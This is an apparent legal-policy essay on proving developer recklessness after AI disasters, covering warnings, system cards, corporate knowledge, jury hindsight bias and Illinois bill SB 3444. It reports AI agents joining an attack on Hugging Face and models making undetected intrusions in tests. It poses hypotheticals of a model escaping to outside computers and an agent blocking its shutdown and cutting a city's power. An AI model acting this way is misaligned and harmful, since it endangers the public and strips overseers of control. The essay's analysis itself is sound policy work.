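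A developer can also argue that the bus driver's mistake was to drive when she couldn't see the edge. If she had good headlights and meant to stop in time, she might not be reckless. It therefore matters most whether the people in charge believed they would recognise a dangerous model before it was too late. On that question, Hubinger's remark that there is no plan for superintelligence and the warning to investors about progress outrunning evaluation are both more damaging than his 10% estimate.

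General warnings therefore seem fairly strong evidence in a case about building self-improving AI, and weak evidence in a case about releasing an ordinary model in 2026. Either way, anyone who gave such a warning would find it very hard to claim, as Gordon did, that they saw no risk at all.

### How specific does a warning have to be?

Two cases in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, suggest an answer. In *People v. Knoller*, a woman in California kept two huge dogs that killed a neighbour. People had told her that the dogs had killed livestock and advised her to muzzle them. The dogs had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs about thirty times, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of crimes including involuntary manslaughter. She didn't need to know which neighbour the dogs would attack, but the warnings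 were about these dogs rather than dogs in general.

A self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. People in the industry knew that self-driving cars might hit people, but that general knowledge did not lead to a charge against the company.

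AI developers now have warnings of the more specific kind. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the July attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". Investigators found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part. Before the attack, OpenAI was in roughly the same position as the company in Tempe. If it ran a similar test again without fixing the weaknesses it had found, and the agents hurt someone, its position would be closer to Knoller's.

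After the attack, Anthropic checked its own tests and found three intrusions it hadn't noticed. Its models had internet access because staff had wrongly believed the test environments were sealed. The staff may have been careless, but they can't have consciously disregarded a connection they didn't know about.

### What do system cards and risk thresholds prove?

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, the tests it ran and the risks it found. A prosecutor would find it more useful than a speech because it concerns one model and the developer writes it around the time of release.

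Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and only a few trusted partners can use it. This shows that Anthropic thought the unrestricted model too dangerous to give to everyone, and that it acted on that belief. The system card would help a prosecutor prove that Anthropic knew of the risk, but it would also make it harder to prove that the company disregarded it.

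The wording of a threshold decision also matters, because a company that can't rule out a risk is aware that it's possible but may think it likely or very unlikely. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic was similarly unsure when it added its biological safeguards. Neither decision was a finding that the model was dangerous.

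OpenAI had released Astra by 9 September. A prosecutor would want to know what happened during the delay before the release. The delay would be some of the company's best evidence if engineers had added safeguards or better tests had reassured them, but some of the prosecutor's best evidence if nothing had changed except the deadline.

### What do resignations and internal warnings add?

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports a distinction he drew between them that would be useful to a prosecutor. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the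 risks but feel locked in a race. If he is right, Anthropic is closer to recklessness and OpenAI to negligence, although few people would think OpenAI's attitude was better.

Coxon also said that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private, which is the best answer to the suggestion that the public warnings are marketing. He gave up his equity to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had little to gain from raising the company's value. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

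American rules of evidence usually let a court use an employee's statement about her work against her employer if she made it while she worked there. Hubinger's and Marks's posts probably qualify, even though Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity. Coxon posted after resigning, so a prosecutor would need to call him as a witness. He could then repeat what executives had told him, which would be far stronger evidence than his opinion of them.

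David Robinson, who left OpenAI that autumn, might be a better witness about particular releases. He helped draft the company's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". His October essay can't show what his superiors knew in June, but if he told them this before a launch, with reasons that applied to that model, they were on notice.

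The companies' replies are also evidence of awareness, because both companies claim to have acted on the risk rather than denying it. OpenAI told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Anthropic pointed to its safeguards, according to City AM. David Robinson wrote that his former colleagues at OpenAI "try to make good choices", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. That helps OpenAI by making them sound less indifferent, but well-meaning people can still knowingly run a terrible risk.

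Courts should be careful with warnings from people who resign, because the most worried employees are the most likely to leave. A company with thousands of staff will usually have someone who thinks its next product is dangerous. A warning deserves more weight if it came from someone whose job was to assess the danger, described something others could check, and reached a person who could stop the release.

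### Whose awareness is the company's?

A company has no mind of its own, so courts have to attribute a person's mental state to it. Under federal law, a company is criminally responsible for what its employees, even junior ones, do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit.

Homicide and endangerment are mostly state crimes, and many states require more to convict a company. For most serious crimes, the Model Penal Code allows a company to be convicted only if its board or a senior manager authorised, ordered, committed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. A developer whose testers knew of a danger might therefore escape conviction if they never told anyone senior.

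Even if no single employee knew enough, some courts would add together what employees knew and treat the company as knowing all of it. Suppose Ana knows that a model can help to make a poison, Ben knows that its filter has stopped working, and Carla releases it without knowing either fact. These courts would treat the company as knowing both facts, although none of the three knowingly released an unfiltered model that can help to make a poison.

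The best-known example is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The judge told the jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, the bank knew all the parts. An appeal court approved this instruction, partly because companies divide up their work and could otherwise avoid liability by splitting knowledge among their employees.

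Other courts have resisted combining what different employees know. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case under the False Claims Act, a federal appeal court overturned a verdict because the jury might have found the company liable by adding together pieces of innocent knowledge. The court's approach seems the better one for recklessness. Ana, Ben and Carla's company communicates badly, which may be negligent or worse, but nobody in it has consciously disregarded a risk. A prosecutor would do better to look for a manager who knew that warnings weren't getting through and did nothing.

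Pooling is even less suitable for disputed risks, because courts can add facts together but not opinions. Suppose Hilda, who puts the risk at 20%, and Gordon, who puts it at zero, work for the same company. That doesn't mean the company believes the risk is 20%, or the average of 10%. A court would have to decide whose opinion to attribute to the company, and the sensible choice is the opinion of whoever decided to release the model.

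England traditionally attributed to a company only the mental states of the very few people who formed its "directing mind", which made large companies hard to convict. In 2023, Parliament allowed prosecutors to rely on senior managers, at first only for economic crimes such as fraud, and it has since widened the rule. According to Slabe, the test is now whether the person who acted was a senior manager acting within their authority. The 2023 Act defined senior managers as people with a significant role in running the whole company or a substantial part of it. The head of a large research division might well qualify, but the author of a system card probably wouldn't.

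The wider rule still requires one senior manager to commit the whole offence. If the head of safety believes a model is dangerous, but the chief executive sincerely doesn't and releases it, neither of them both believed in the risk and took it. The company would probably not be reckless, unless the head of safety had the authority to block the release but allowed it.

Neither country attributes to a company what its AI systems "know", because an AI system isn't an employee. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system as an employee if the company controls and benefits from it, and would infer the company's mental state from patterns of harmful behaviour. Slabe objects that such patterns may be hard to prove. They would also be better evidence about the model than about whether any person had recognised the danger.

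### A file on a misuse risk

Suppose a company discovers in March that a new model, without its filter, helps novices plan a poisoning. The company improves the filter. In April, a tester finds that the filter doesn't work in the version for business customers. The head of safety emails the head of product that fixing it will take two weeks. The head of product replies, "Launch on Monday and fix it after." Ten days after the launch, a customer uses that version to poison four people.

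| Evidence | What it proves | The company's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive signed the 2023 statement | He thought AI could be dangerous | That had nothing to do with this model |
| The March test | Staff knew what the model could do without a filter | We improved the filter because of it |
| The system card | The company took the danger seriously | We said so openly and acted on it |
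| The tester's report | Someone knew about the gap | She had no say over the launch |
| The two emails | The person who decided to launch knew about the gap | Few customers had access, and for only two weeks |

The emails are the most important evidence. If the head of product had also read the March results, she knew both that the model was dangerous and that customers would have it without protection. The same combination helped to convict Miteni's managers. In its reply to the emails, the company disputes how large the risk was and whether it was justified, but doesn't deny knowing about it. A two-week delay is a small sacrifice for keeping a model that gives advice on poisoning off the market.

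Without the emails, the case would probably fail. If nobody had noticed the gap, the company would be negligent at most. Something like this has happened, fortunately without any known poisoning. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post, describes Anthropic's disclosure that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had left a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards for eleven months before the company noticed.

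A prosecutor should charge the company with recklessly causing the deaths, not with helping the poisoner. American law generally makes someone an accomplice only if they intended to help. Prosecutors once charged FedEx over its deliveries for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that officials had repeatedly warned it. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted they could prove that FedEx knew about the illegal drugs and intended them to be distributed.

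### A file on loss of control

Suppose a developer with Anthropic's public record trains a more powerful model for internal use. The model escapes to outside computers and disrupts several hospitals, and patients die. The prosecutor has the 2023 statement, Amodei's probabilities, the prospectus and the resignations, but no email about a broken filter.

The most relevant document would be the company's latest assessment of its own models. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of the summer's cyber incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post, summarises Anthropic's argument, which depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight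 undetected. Anthropic admitted that the Hugging Face attack had made it less confident in one supporting argument. It also hadn't yet reviewed the records of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

A prosecutor would argue that the company knew the risk was growing, knew its reasoning had weakened, and carried on with records still unread. The defence would answer that the company wrote 186 pages about the risk, honestly concluded that it was low, and published its own doubts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. A company that didn't care about the risk would be unlikely to do that, but the disclosure may also show that Anthropic knew enough that it should have waited.

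Both sides would then argue about the word "low", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The prosecutor would look for messages where the assessors gave numbers. Hubinger would be an awkward witness for either side, since he thinks AI may well kill everyone but considered current models low-risk. His testimony would hurt the company only if the escaped model was the kind he fears, such as one that AI systems had largely designed.

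The current file probably proves awareness of some risk, but not of a substantial risk from this model. That could change if it also showed that engineers had reported during training that the model was trying to copy itself elsewhere, and that an executive had told them to continue. Like Knoller's thirty incidents, the report would be evidence of awareness of a specific danger. It would also make the general statements much more damaging, because executives who had warned for years that models might try to escape could hardly say they hadn't understood the engineers' report.

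## Does studying a danger make a company look more reckless?

In the imagined poisoning case, the prosecutor can use a tester's report and two emails to prove that the company was aware of the risk. Suppose a rival company sells the same model but employs no testers. The same customer could poison the same four people, and there would be no report or emails to prove awareness. The rival would be negligent at most, although it did less to protect people.

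Any rule that makes guilt depend on awareness can make a company look more reckless for having studied a danger. That isn't unfair in itself, because managers who knew about a danger and launched anyway behaved worse than managers who had no idea. But companies know the rule in advance, and some may decide that it is legally safer not to study the danger.

### Why would a company avoid testing its products?

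In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argued that American courts gave chemical companies good reason not to study their products. A woman who sues over her cancer must produce research showing that the chemical can cause it. If nobody has done the research, she normally loses. She can hardly do it herself, since a government study of a single chemical took six to eight years. Wagner reported that more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research.

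Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance" and contrasts it with a "penalty for knowledge". If a company tests its product and finds a hazard, it has produced evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Even thorough testing that finds nothing doesn't reliably protect the company. Some states accept the defence that a manufacturer did all the testing that science allowed at the time, but others don't, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. Even in a state that accepts the defence, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short.

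A company has less incentive to avoid studying a danger when people fall ill at once, as they did after using the German leather sprays, because they can prove the cause without the company's research. The incentive is probably strongest for slow-acting products already on the market, because a new study can prove that past exposure was dangerous but can't undo it.

Wagner wrote mainly about proving causation. A recklessness standard makes the problem worse, because a study that shows a product is harmful may also show that the company knew about the harm.

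### Is the problem worse for AI developers?

Ramakrishnan thinks that companies avoiding safety research for fear of lawsuits may be a bigger problem in AI than in other industries. Regulators can order carmakers and chemical companies to test their products, and can punish them for hiding the results. AI developers face much less of this pressure, so they have less reason to do the research despite the legal risk. Society also depends on them more for this, because they employ most of the leading experts and control the models that researchers would need to study.

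The lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides show how safety work can become evidence against a company. Some plaintiffs allege that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave before release). Another complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. These allegations are serious if true, but a company with no safety staff could not be accused of overruling them.

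A developer can also avoid creating evidence by letting anyone download its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can log what customers do with it, but if anyone can download the model, the victims of a cyberattack may never prove that the attacker used it. Ramakrishnan points out that the more dangerous way to release a model can therefore carry less legal risk for the developer.

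Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Juries would still need evidence of bad conduct to award punitive damages, so damaging internal records would still be expensive for a company. Plaintiffs would also benefit more from proof that the model caused the harm, since they would need little else to win.

The incentive to avoid studying dangers clearly isn't overwhelming, since OpenAI has relied on its testing in its defence and Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models. Developers have other reasons to test, including protecting their reputations and keeping employees who would leave if testing stopped. But outsiders can read only about the tests a company ran, so they can't easily tell what it chose not to investigate.

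### What if a company deliberately avoids finding out?

The main legal doctrine on this question is willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. The leading American case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, available on FindLaw), which concerned deep fryers.

The French company SEB had patented a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one locally that had no US patent markings and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha started supplying its fryers to an American company.

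The Supreme Court ruled against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. It held that SEB had to prove knowledge, but that willful blindness could count as knowledge if Pentalpha believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A jury could easily infer both from Pentalpha's choice of an unmarked fryer and its silence towards the lawyer.

This was a civil case, but the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011). *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) recommends using the doctrine to counter the incentive to stay ignorant. It quotes Judge Jed Rakoff's suggestion that a senior banker who saw growing signs of mortgage fraud before 2008 might have asked no questions because he didn't want to hear the answers.

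The doctrine would work well against a manager who strongly suspects that a filter is broken and tells the tester not to check, because a test would show whether the filter works. It works much less well for loss of control. Pentalpha's lawyer could have found the patent in a public register, but a developer has no register or test that will show whether a far more capable model would stay under control.

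Wagner distinguishes preventable uncertainty, which a company could remove by paying for ordinary research, from what the physicist Alvin Weinberg called "trans-scientific" questions, which sound scientific but can't be answered by scientists. To be 95% confident that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, for instance, a researcher would need to feed it to three million animals and keep another three million for comparison. Whether today's model helps a novice make poison is a preventable uncertainty. The question of whether superintelligence would take over is, for now, much closer to Weinberg's kind, so a company can't be accused of ignoring the answer.

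The two conditions are also hard to meet. Hilda's 20% estimate is frightening, but it is probably not a "high probability" that her model is dangerous. The Supreme Court also requires active efforts to avoid the truth, and a developer that just spends its money on other research might not meet that condition. Cancelling a study after alarming early results would be much closer to what Pentalpha did.

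Willful blindness adds little to a charge of recklessness. The Supreme Court designed the test for willful blindness to be stricter than the one for recklessness, so anyone who meets it is already aware of a substantial risk. The doctrine mainly helps prosecutors with offences that require knowledge, such as knowing endangerment. It doesn't cover a developer who suspected little because he didn't look.

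### Do jurors punish companies for weighing costs against lives?

A company deciding whether to study a risk also has to consider how a jury would react to the study. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. The jury made the award partly because the company had compared the cost of design changes with the cost of burn injuries. The trial judge later cut it to about $1.1 billion.

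In another case, a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler could have changed the latch for $100,000 in tooling and 50 cents a vehicle, but thought the defect posed no significant risk. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeal court later threw out.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi thinks juries in such cases punish companies for analysing the risk at all. He tested this on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each read about a car accident, and he varied whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand. In the published version of the study, even a sound analysis didn't make punitive damages less likely. In the working-paper abstract of *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi goes further, writing that such analyses "boost the frequency" of punitive awards.

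Participants also awarded more when the company had placed a higher value on a life. This is perverse, because a higher value leads a company to spend more on safety. Suppose a repair would save ten lives and costs $50 million, or $5 million per life. A company that values a life at $3 million won't pay for it, while one that values a life at $6 million will. If the repair costs $100 million instead, neither will pay. But a jury that sees the $6 million figure may use it as a starting point for damages and punish the more cautious company more heavily.

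In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepts Viscusi's findings for the sake of argument but suggests they may reflect a clash of values rather than a mistake. Many people think it is wrong to trade lives for money, as the outcry over Ford's calculations about the Pinto showed. On that view, the jurors understood the analysis and disapproved of it. This is a reasonable position, but it still gives companies a bad incentive not to write such analysis down, and a company that makes the same trade without a written analysis is no more humane.

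*Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002) reports later experiments in which mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the size of the award depended on how the company's lawyers presented the analysis. When Viscusi gave people model instructions intended to produce efficient awards, they couldn't or wouldn't follow them.

### How much does hindsight change the verdict?

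Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after something has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. *What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) compared its effect on 277 mock jurors and 95 state judges. All of them read or heard about a railroad that safety officials had ordered to stop running trains until it repaired its track.

In one version, there had been no accident, and participants decided whether to lift the order. In the other, a train derailed and polluted a river before the order took effect, and participants decided whether the railroad had been reckless enough to owe punitive damages. The researchers told them to judge the risk as it had looked before the accident.

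When there was no accident, 33% of the mock jurors ruled against the railroad, compared with 67% when there was one. For judges, the figures were 15% and 25%, a difference small enough that it could be chance in a group that size. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges would handle punitive damages better than jurors.

The juror figures came from a study that Reid Hastie ran with David Schkade and John Payne. They asked some participants to act as jurors and the rest to respond as ordinary citizens. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert (1999) separated the two groups using data that Hastie gave him.

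| Who decided | Ruled against the railroad: no accident | Ruled against it: accident | Average estimated chance of a serious accident: no accident | Average estimated chance: accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People acting as jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| People acting as citizens | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

The people acting as jurors changed their verdicts much less than the citizens did. The judges raised their estimates of the risk by 16 percentage points and the jurors by 19, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The clearest difference between them is that the judges were more favourable to the railroad from the start. That could be because they were attending a course in law and economics, which may attract judges who sympathise with business.

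The size of the loss made almost no difference to the verdicts. Some mock jurors read that the accident did $24 million in damage and others that it did $240,000, and about two-thirds of each group ruled against the railroad. The repair would have cost $2.3 million, so on a simple comparison of costs, even a certain loss of $240,000 wouldn't have justified it. But as Lempert points out, jurors may have thought the railroad was lucky that the accident wasn't worse.

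### How good are these experiments?

Exxon helped pay for Hastie and Viscusi's research while fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Lempert reports that, in its appeal, the company cited related research it had funded. He had worked with Hastie and vouches for his integrity, so he doesn't dismiss the study because of its funding. He worries that a company can distort the overall picture by choosing which questions to fund, even if every researcher is honest.

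His best objections are to the design. The two versions of the story differed in more than whether an accident had happened. Participants who read the version without an accident learned that derailments usually do little damage and that a typical train of about a hundred cars had at most one carrying detergent, the only dangerous cargo. The other participants read instead that 19,000 gallons of detergent had devastated a trout hatchery and that a court had already found the railroad negligent. They might have estimated a higher risk even if hindsight had no effect.

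The mock jurors also watched a fifteen-minute video and never discussed the case with each other. In a real trial, the defence would spend days showing how things had looked at the time. MacCoun reports that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, and that at least two other studies have found the bias in judges.

These are strong reasons not to rely on the doubling from 33% to 67%, but they give us little reason to think jurors are immune to hindsight bias. Lempert himself expects jurors to show some, as nearly everyone does.

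The experiments also don't show that real juries often award punitive damages. A 2002 book by Viscusi, Hastie and others, which Feigenson reviews in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, argues that jurors award them too often and too unpredictably. But the legal scholar David Luban told Multinational Monitor (1999) that punitive damages follow only about 3% of plaintiffs' jury victories, with a median of about $50,000. Both could be right, since a few enormous awards can frighten companies even if most are small.

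### Can jurors judge accident rates and mental states?

Rapp cites an experiment in which Viscusi and the economist Richard Zeckhauser gave accident figures to 422 jury-eligible adults. People paid attention to the number of accidents but mostly ignored how much business the company did. If one company has ten accidents in a million deliveries and another has five in a hundred thousand, the second is five times as dangerous per delivery, but jurors may think worse of the first. Jurors might also judge a chatbot company with a billion users harshly, because it could have many terrible cases even if the risk to each user were tiny.

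Francis Shen and colleagues tested in 2011 whether people can tell the Model Penal Code's mental states apart. Participants read short stories about people who caused harm. They were good at distinguishing purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but couldn't reliably tell knowing conduct from reckless conduct. That confusion matters most where the law punishes knowing conduct much more heavily than reckless conduct, as it often does in homicide. For a disputed risk, the line between recklessness and negligence matters more. Jurors would find that line harder to draw than Shen's participants did, because they would have to infer what the defendant was thinking, which the stories stated.

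### What would happen at a trial after an AI disaster?

A disaster is evidence about which experts were right. Suppose that before an accident, the evidence makes it equally likely that the true risk is 10% or 0.1%. A reasonable person would put the risk at about 5%. If the accident happens, that person should become about 99% sure that the higher figure was correct. Jurors who think the worried experts were right would therefore be reasoning well. But to judge fairly what a reasonable person would have estimated before the accident, they would have to set aside what it taught them and go back to 5%.

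Lempert makes a similar distinction. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, people could estimate the risk of launching in cold weather much better. That knowledge helps people decide how to launch the next shuttle, but it is unfair to punish someone for failing to use information that only the accident revealed.

The experiments suggest that a jury would overestimate how obvious the danger had been, and that documents comparing lives with benefits would hurt the developer even if the comparison was sensible. Anthropic's current policy requires the company to explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks, which is close to what Viscusi's participants punished. Having a judge decide the case instead might not help much.

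Hindsight presumably favors the defendant in an endangerment trial when nobody has been hurt. Jurors would know that the model had been running for two years without a catastrophe, and might conclude too easily that it had never been dangerous.

None of these experiments tested a danger that experts dispute. In the railroad case, safety officials had already declared the track unsafe. Real trials over disputed science offer some reassurance. Lempert notes that most juries in cases about Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that plaintiffs blamed for birth defects, found for the defendants. The experiments are also weak evidence about criminal trials, where jurors need proof beyond reasonable doubt. After a large enough disaster, courts might also have trouble finding twelve jurors who hadn't lost someone in it.

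### Could the law reward companies for looking?

Lempert suggests that judging companies in hindsight has an advantage. If courts look only at what a company knew before an accident, companies benefit from not investigating dangers, and fear of an angry jury may counteract this. But Viscusi's results suggest that a jury may be just as angry, or angrier, with a company that studied the danger. If so, hindsight gives companies a reason to prevent accidents whether or not they studied the danger, but no reason to keep records.

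The most direct remedy is to require testing. If every developer must run certain tests, none gains by skipping them. Skipping a test also becomes a violation, which prosecutors can prove without showing that the developer was aware of any danger. Ramakrishnan concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate, and that independent experts or officials need the power to check their work. He doubts that lawsuits alone will ever be enough.

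The penalties would have to be large enough to matter. Regulators fined General Motors the maximum, $35 million, for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that caused thirteen documented deaths (Viscusi 2015, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*). The award in the Malibu case, where the company's own analysis counted against it, was about thirty times as large even after the judge reduced it.

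Legislators could also penalize developers for failing to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan's suggestions include extra damages for a developer that harms someone and hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover such incidents, and personal liability for directors if they never hired independent evaluators and a catastrophe follows. Prosecutors and plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove what anyone believed. But neither the directors nor the company could pay for a catastrophe, so these penalties work only if they deter people beforehand.

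*The Knowledge Remedy* (Lahav, 2020) proposes that when a case depends on research nobody has done, judges make the defendant pay for it. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) builds on the idea. This remedy suits chemicals that stay in use for decades, but it would be slow for AI models, which developers often replace within months.

Protected disclosure would let a company report a danger without creating evidence against itself. American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA and usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule might have persuaded TEPCO to report its tsunami estimate before 2011. But if the protection is too broad, a developer could report every danger it finds, release the model anyway and keep the best proof of its awareness out of court. The rule should protect the report, but not the test results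 behind it or a manager's decision to launch regardless. That would encourage companies to tell regulators what they have found, but it would do less to encourage testing, because the results could still be used against them.

Giving companies legal credit for good-faith evaluation would help keep their study of a danger from making them look more reckless. Wagner lists Colorado and Kentucky among the states that presume a product isn't defective if it met the state of the art, unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. A legislature could create a similar presumption that a developer wasn't reckless if independent evaluators approved its tests and it acted on the results. The approval should come before the release, because a jury deciding after a disaster whether the testing was adequate would be judging with hindsight. A company that found a serious danger and ignored it should get no credit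 for finding it.

Required testing seems the most important of these, since it doesn't depend on how a company expects a jury to react. But no law can require a test that nobody knows how to design. For loss of control, a legislature could instead require developers to record, before training a much more powerful model, how likely they think a catastrophe is, why, and what their strongest critics inside the company think. Such a record would be evidence against a developer who saw a high risk and went ahead, but it would also protect one who had good reasons for seeing a low risk, because jurors could read what the company believed before anyone knew the outcome.

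## How do AI bills, laws and lawsuits use recklessness, and what are the alternatives?

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would make recklessness the central question after an AI disaster. Someone injured by a careless company can usually win compensation by proving negligence. But under the bill, victims of the largest AI accidents couldn't recover anything from a developer that had published the documents it specifies, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

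### What would the Illinois bill do?

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations or $100 million in computing power to train. It covers "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

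To qualify for protection, a developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its test results at release. The protocol must describe how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms and what thresholds it uses, but the bill sets no minimum standard for either. A developer could publish a protocol with one weak test, run that test and qualify. A developer can skip both documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee that a new model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated. It can also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

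The threshold for critical harm creates an odd incentive, because a developer could be better off after a larger accident. If a model's autonomous crime seriously injures 99 people and does little damage to property, all of them can sue for negligence, but if it seriously injures 100, none of them can win without proving something worse than negligence.

### What does "recklessly" mean in the bill?

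The bill doesn't define recklessness, but Illinois's Criminal Code does, in terms very close to the Model Penal Code's. A judge could borrow that definition, and a developer who sincerely saw no danger would then keep the bill's protection.

But the bill is mainly about civil liability, and Illinois civil courts have their own concept of "willful and wanton" conduct, which overlaps with recklessness. In *Schneiderman v. Interstate Transit Lines* (1946), the state's Supreme Court said such conduct can include carelessly failing to discover a danger that ordinary care would have revealed. Under that reading, a developer could lose its protection without being aware of any danger.

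The bill doesn't specify which definition of recklessness applies, though legislators could have settled this in one sentence. The criminal definition seems more likely. The bill describes a model's autonomous crimes as offences that require "intent, recklessness, or negligence", which suggests that its drafters had criminal law in mind and considered recklessness different from negligence. The bill would also have little effect if a court counted careless failures to notice a danger as recklessness.

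They also left open whether victims must prove that the developer was reckless or the developer must prove that it wasn't. A lack of evidence about what the developer's executives believed hurts whichever side has the burden of proof.

### Would the bill protect a developer that sided with the sceptics?

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent that manages electricity networks. Before the release, the developer's head of safety estimates a 3% chance that the agent will escape its operators' control within a year. Several respected outside experts think this is fanciful, and the chief executive agrees with them. Eight months after the release, in January, the agent blocks attempts to shut it down and cuts off a city's power, and 140 people die.

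The deaths are a critical harm, since a person who did this would almost certainly be guilty of a crime. If the company skipped an outside test that it had promised in its protocol, it loses its protection and the victims need to prove only negligence. If the company kept its promises, the case depends on what the chief executive believed.

| What the chief executive believed | If the court uses the Criminal Code's definition | If the court uses the broader civil concept |
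|---|---|---|
| There was no danger | Not reckless | Reckless if ordinary care would have revealed the danger |
| There was a 10% chance that the head of safety was right | Reckless if a 0.3% risk was substantial and the release was an unjustified, gross deviation | Probably the same, but he may also be at fault for not looking further |
| The head of safety was right | Reckless unless the release was justified | Reckless unless the release was justified |

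In the middle row, a 0.3% chance of killing 140 people amounts to 0.42 expected deaths, about two and a half times as many as from one spin of a revolver. A court could call this risk substantial if it adjusts the threshold to the number of deaths, but not if it always requires at least a 1% chance of harm.

The bill would make the victims prove what the chief executive believed about a danger that experts disputed, rather than just show that a reasonable company would have done more to prevent the accident. Their best evidence is the head of safety's estimate, so the bill would give companies another reason not to ask for such estimates.

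### Why does OpenAI support the bill?

According to PPC Land (2026), Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified in favour of SB 3444. She argued that a patchwork of state rules would cause friction without improving safety much, and that state laws work best when they prepare for a national system. The bill fits that argument because it would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules. Another spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

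These are good arguments for a single set of safety rules, but they don't explain why victims should have to prove recklessness. A better argument for the bill is that jurors who have just seen a catastrophe may think any precaution the developer skipped was obviously necessary. Requiring proof of recklessness would give developers some protection against this hindsight bias. But it would also protect companies that were negligent, and jurors can still misjudge in hindsight what an executive knew.

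Anthropic opposes the bill. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for AI developers, told Politico that companies need the threat of liability to make them worry about these risks. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people in its Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The bill's exemption has conditions, so a poll about exemptions in general may overstate opposition to the bill.

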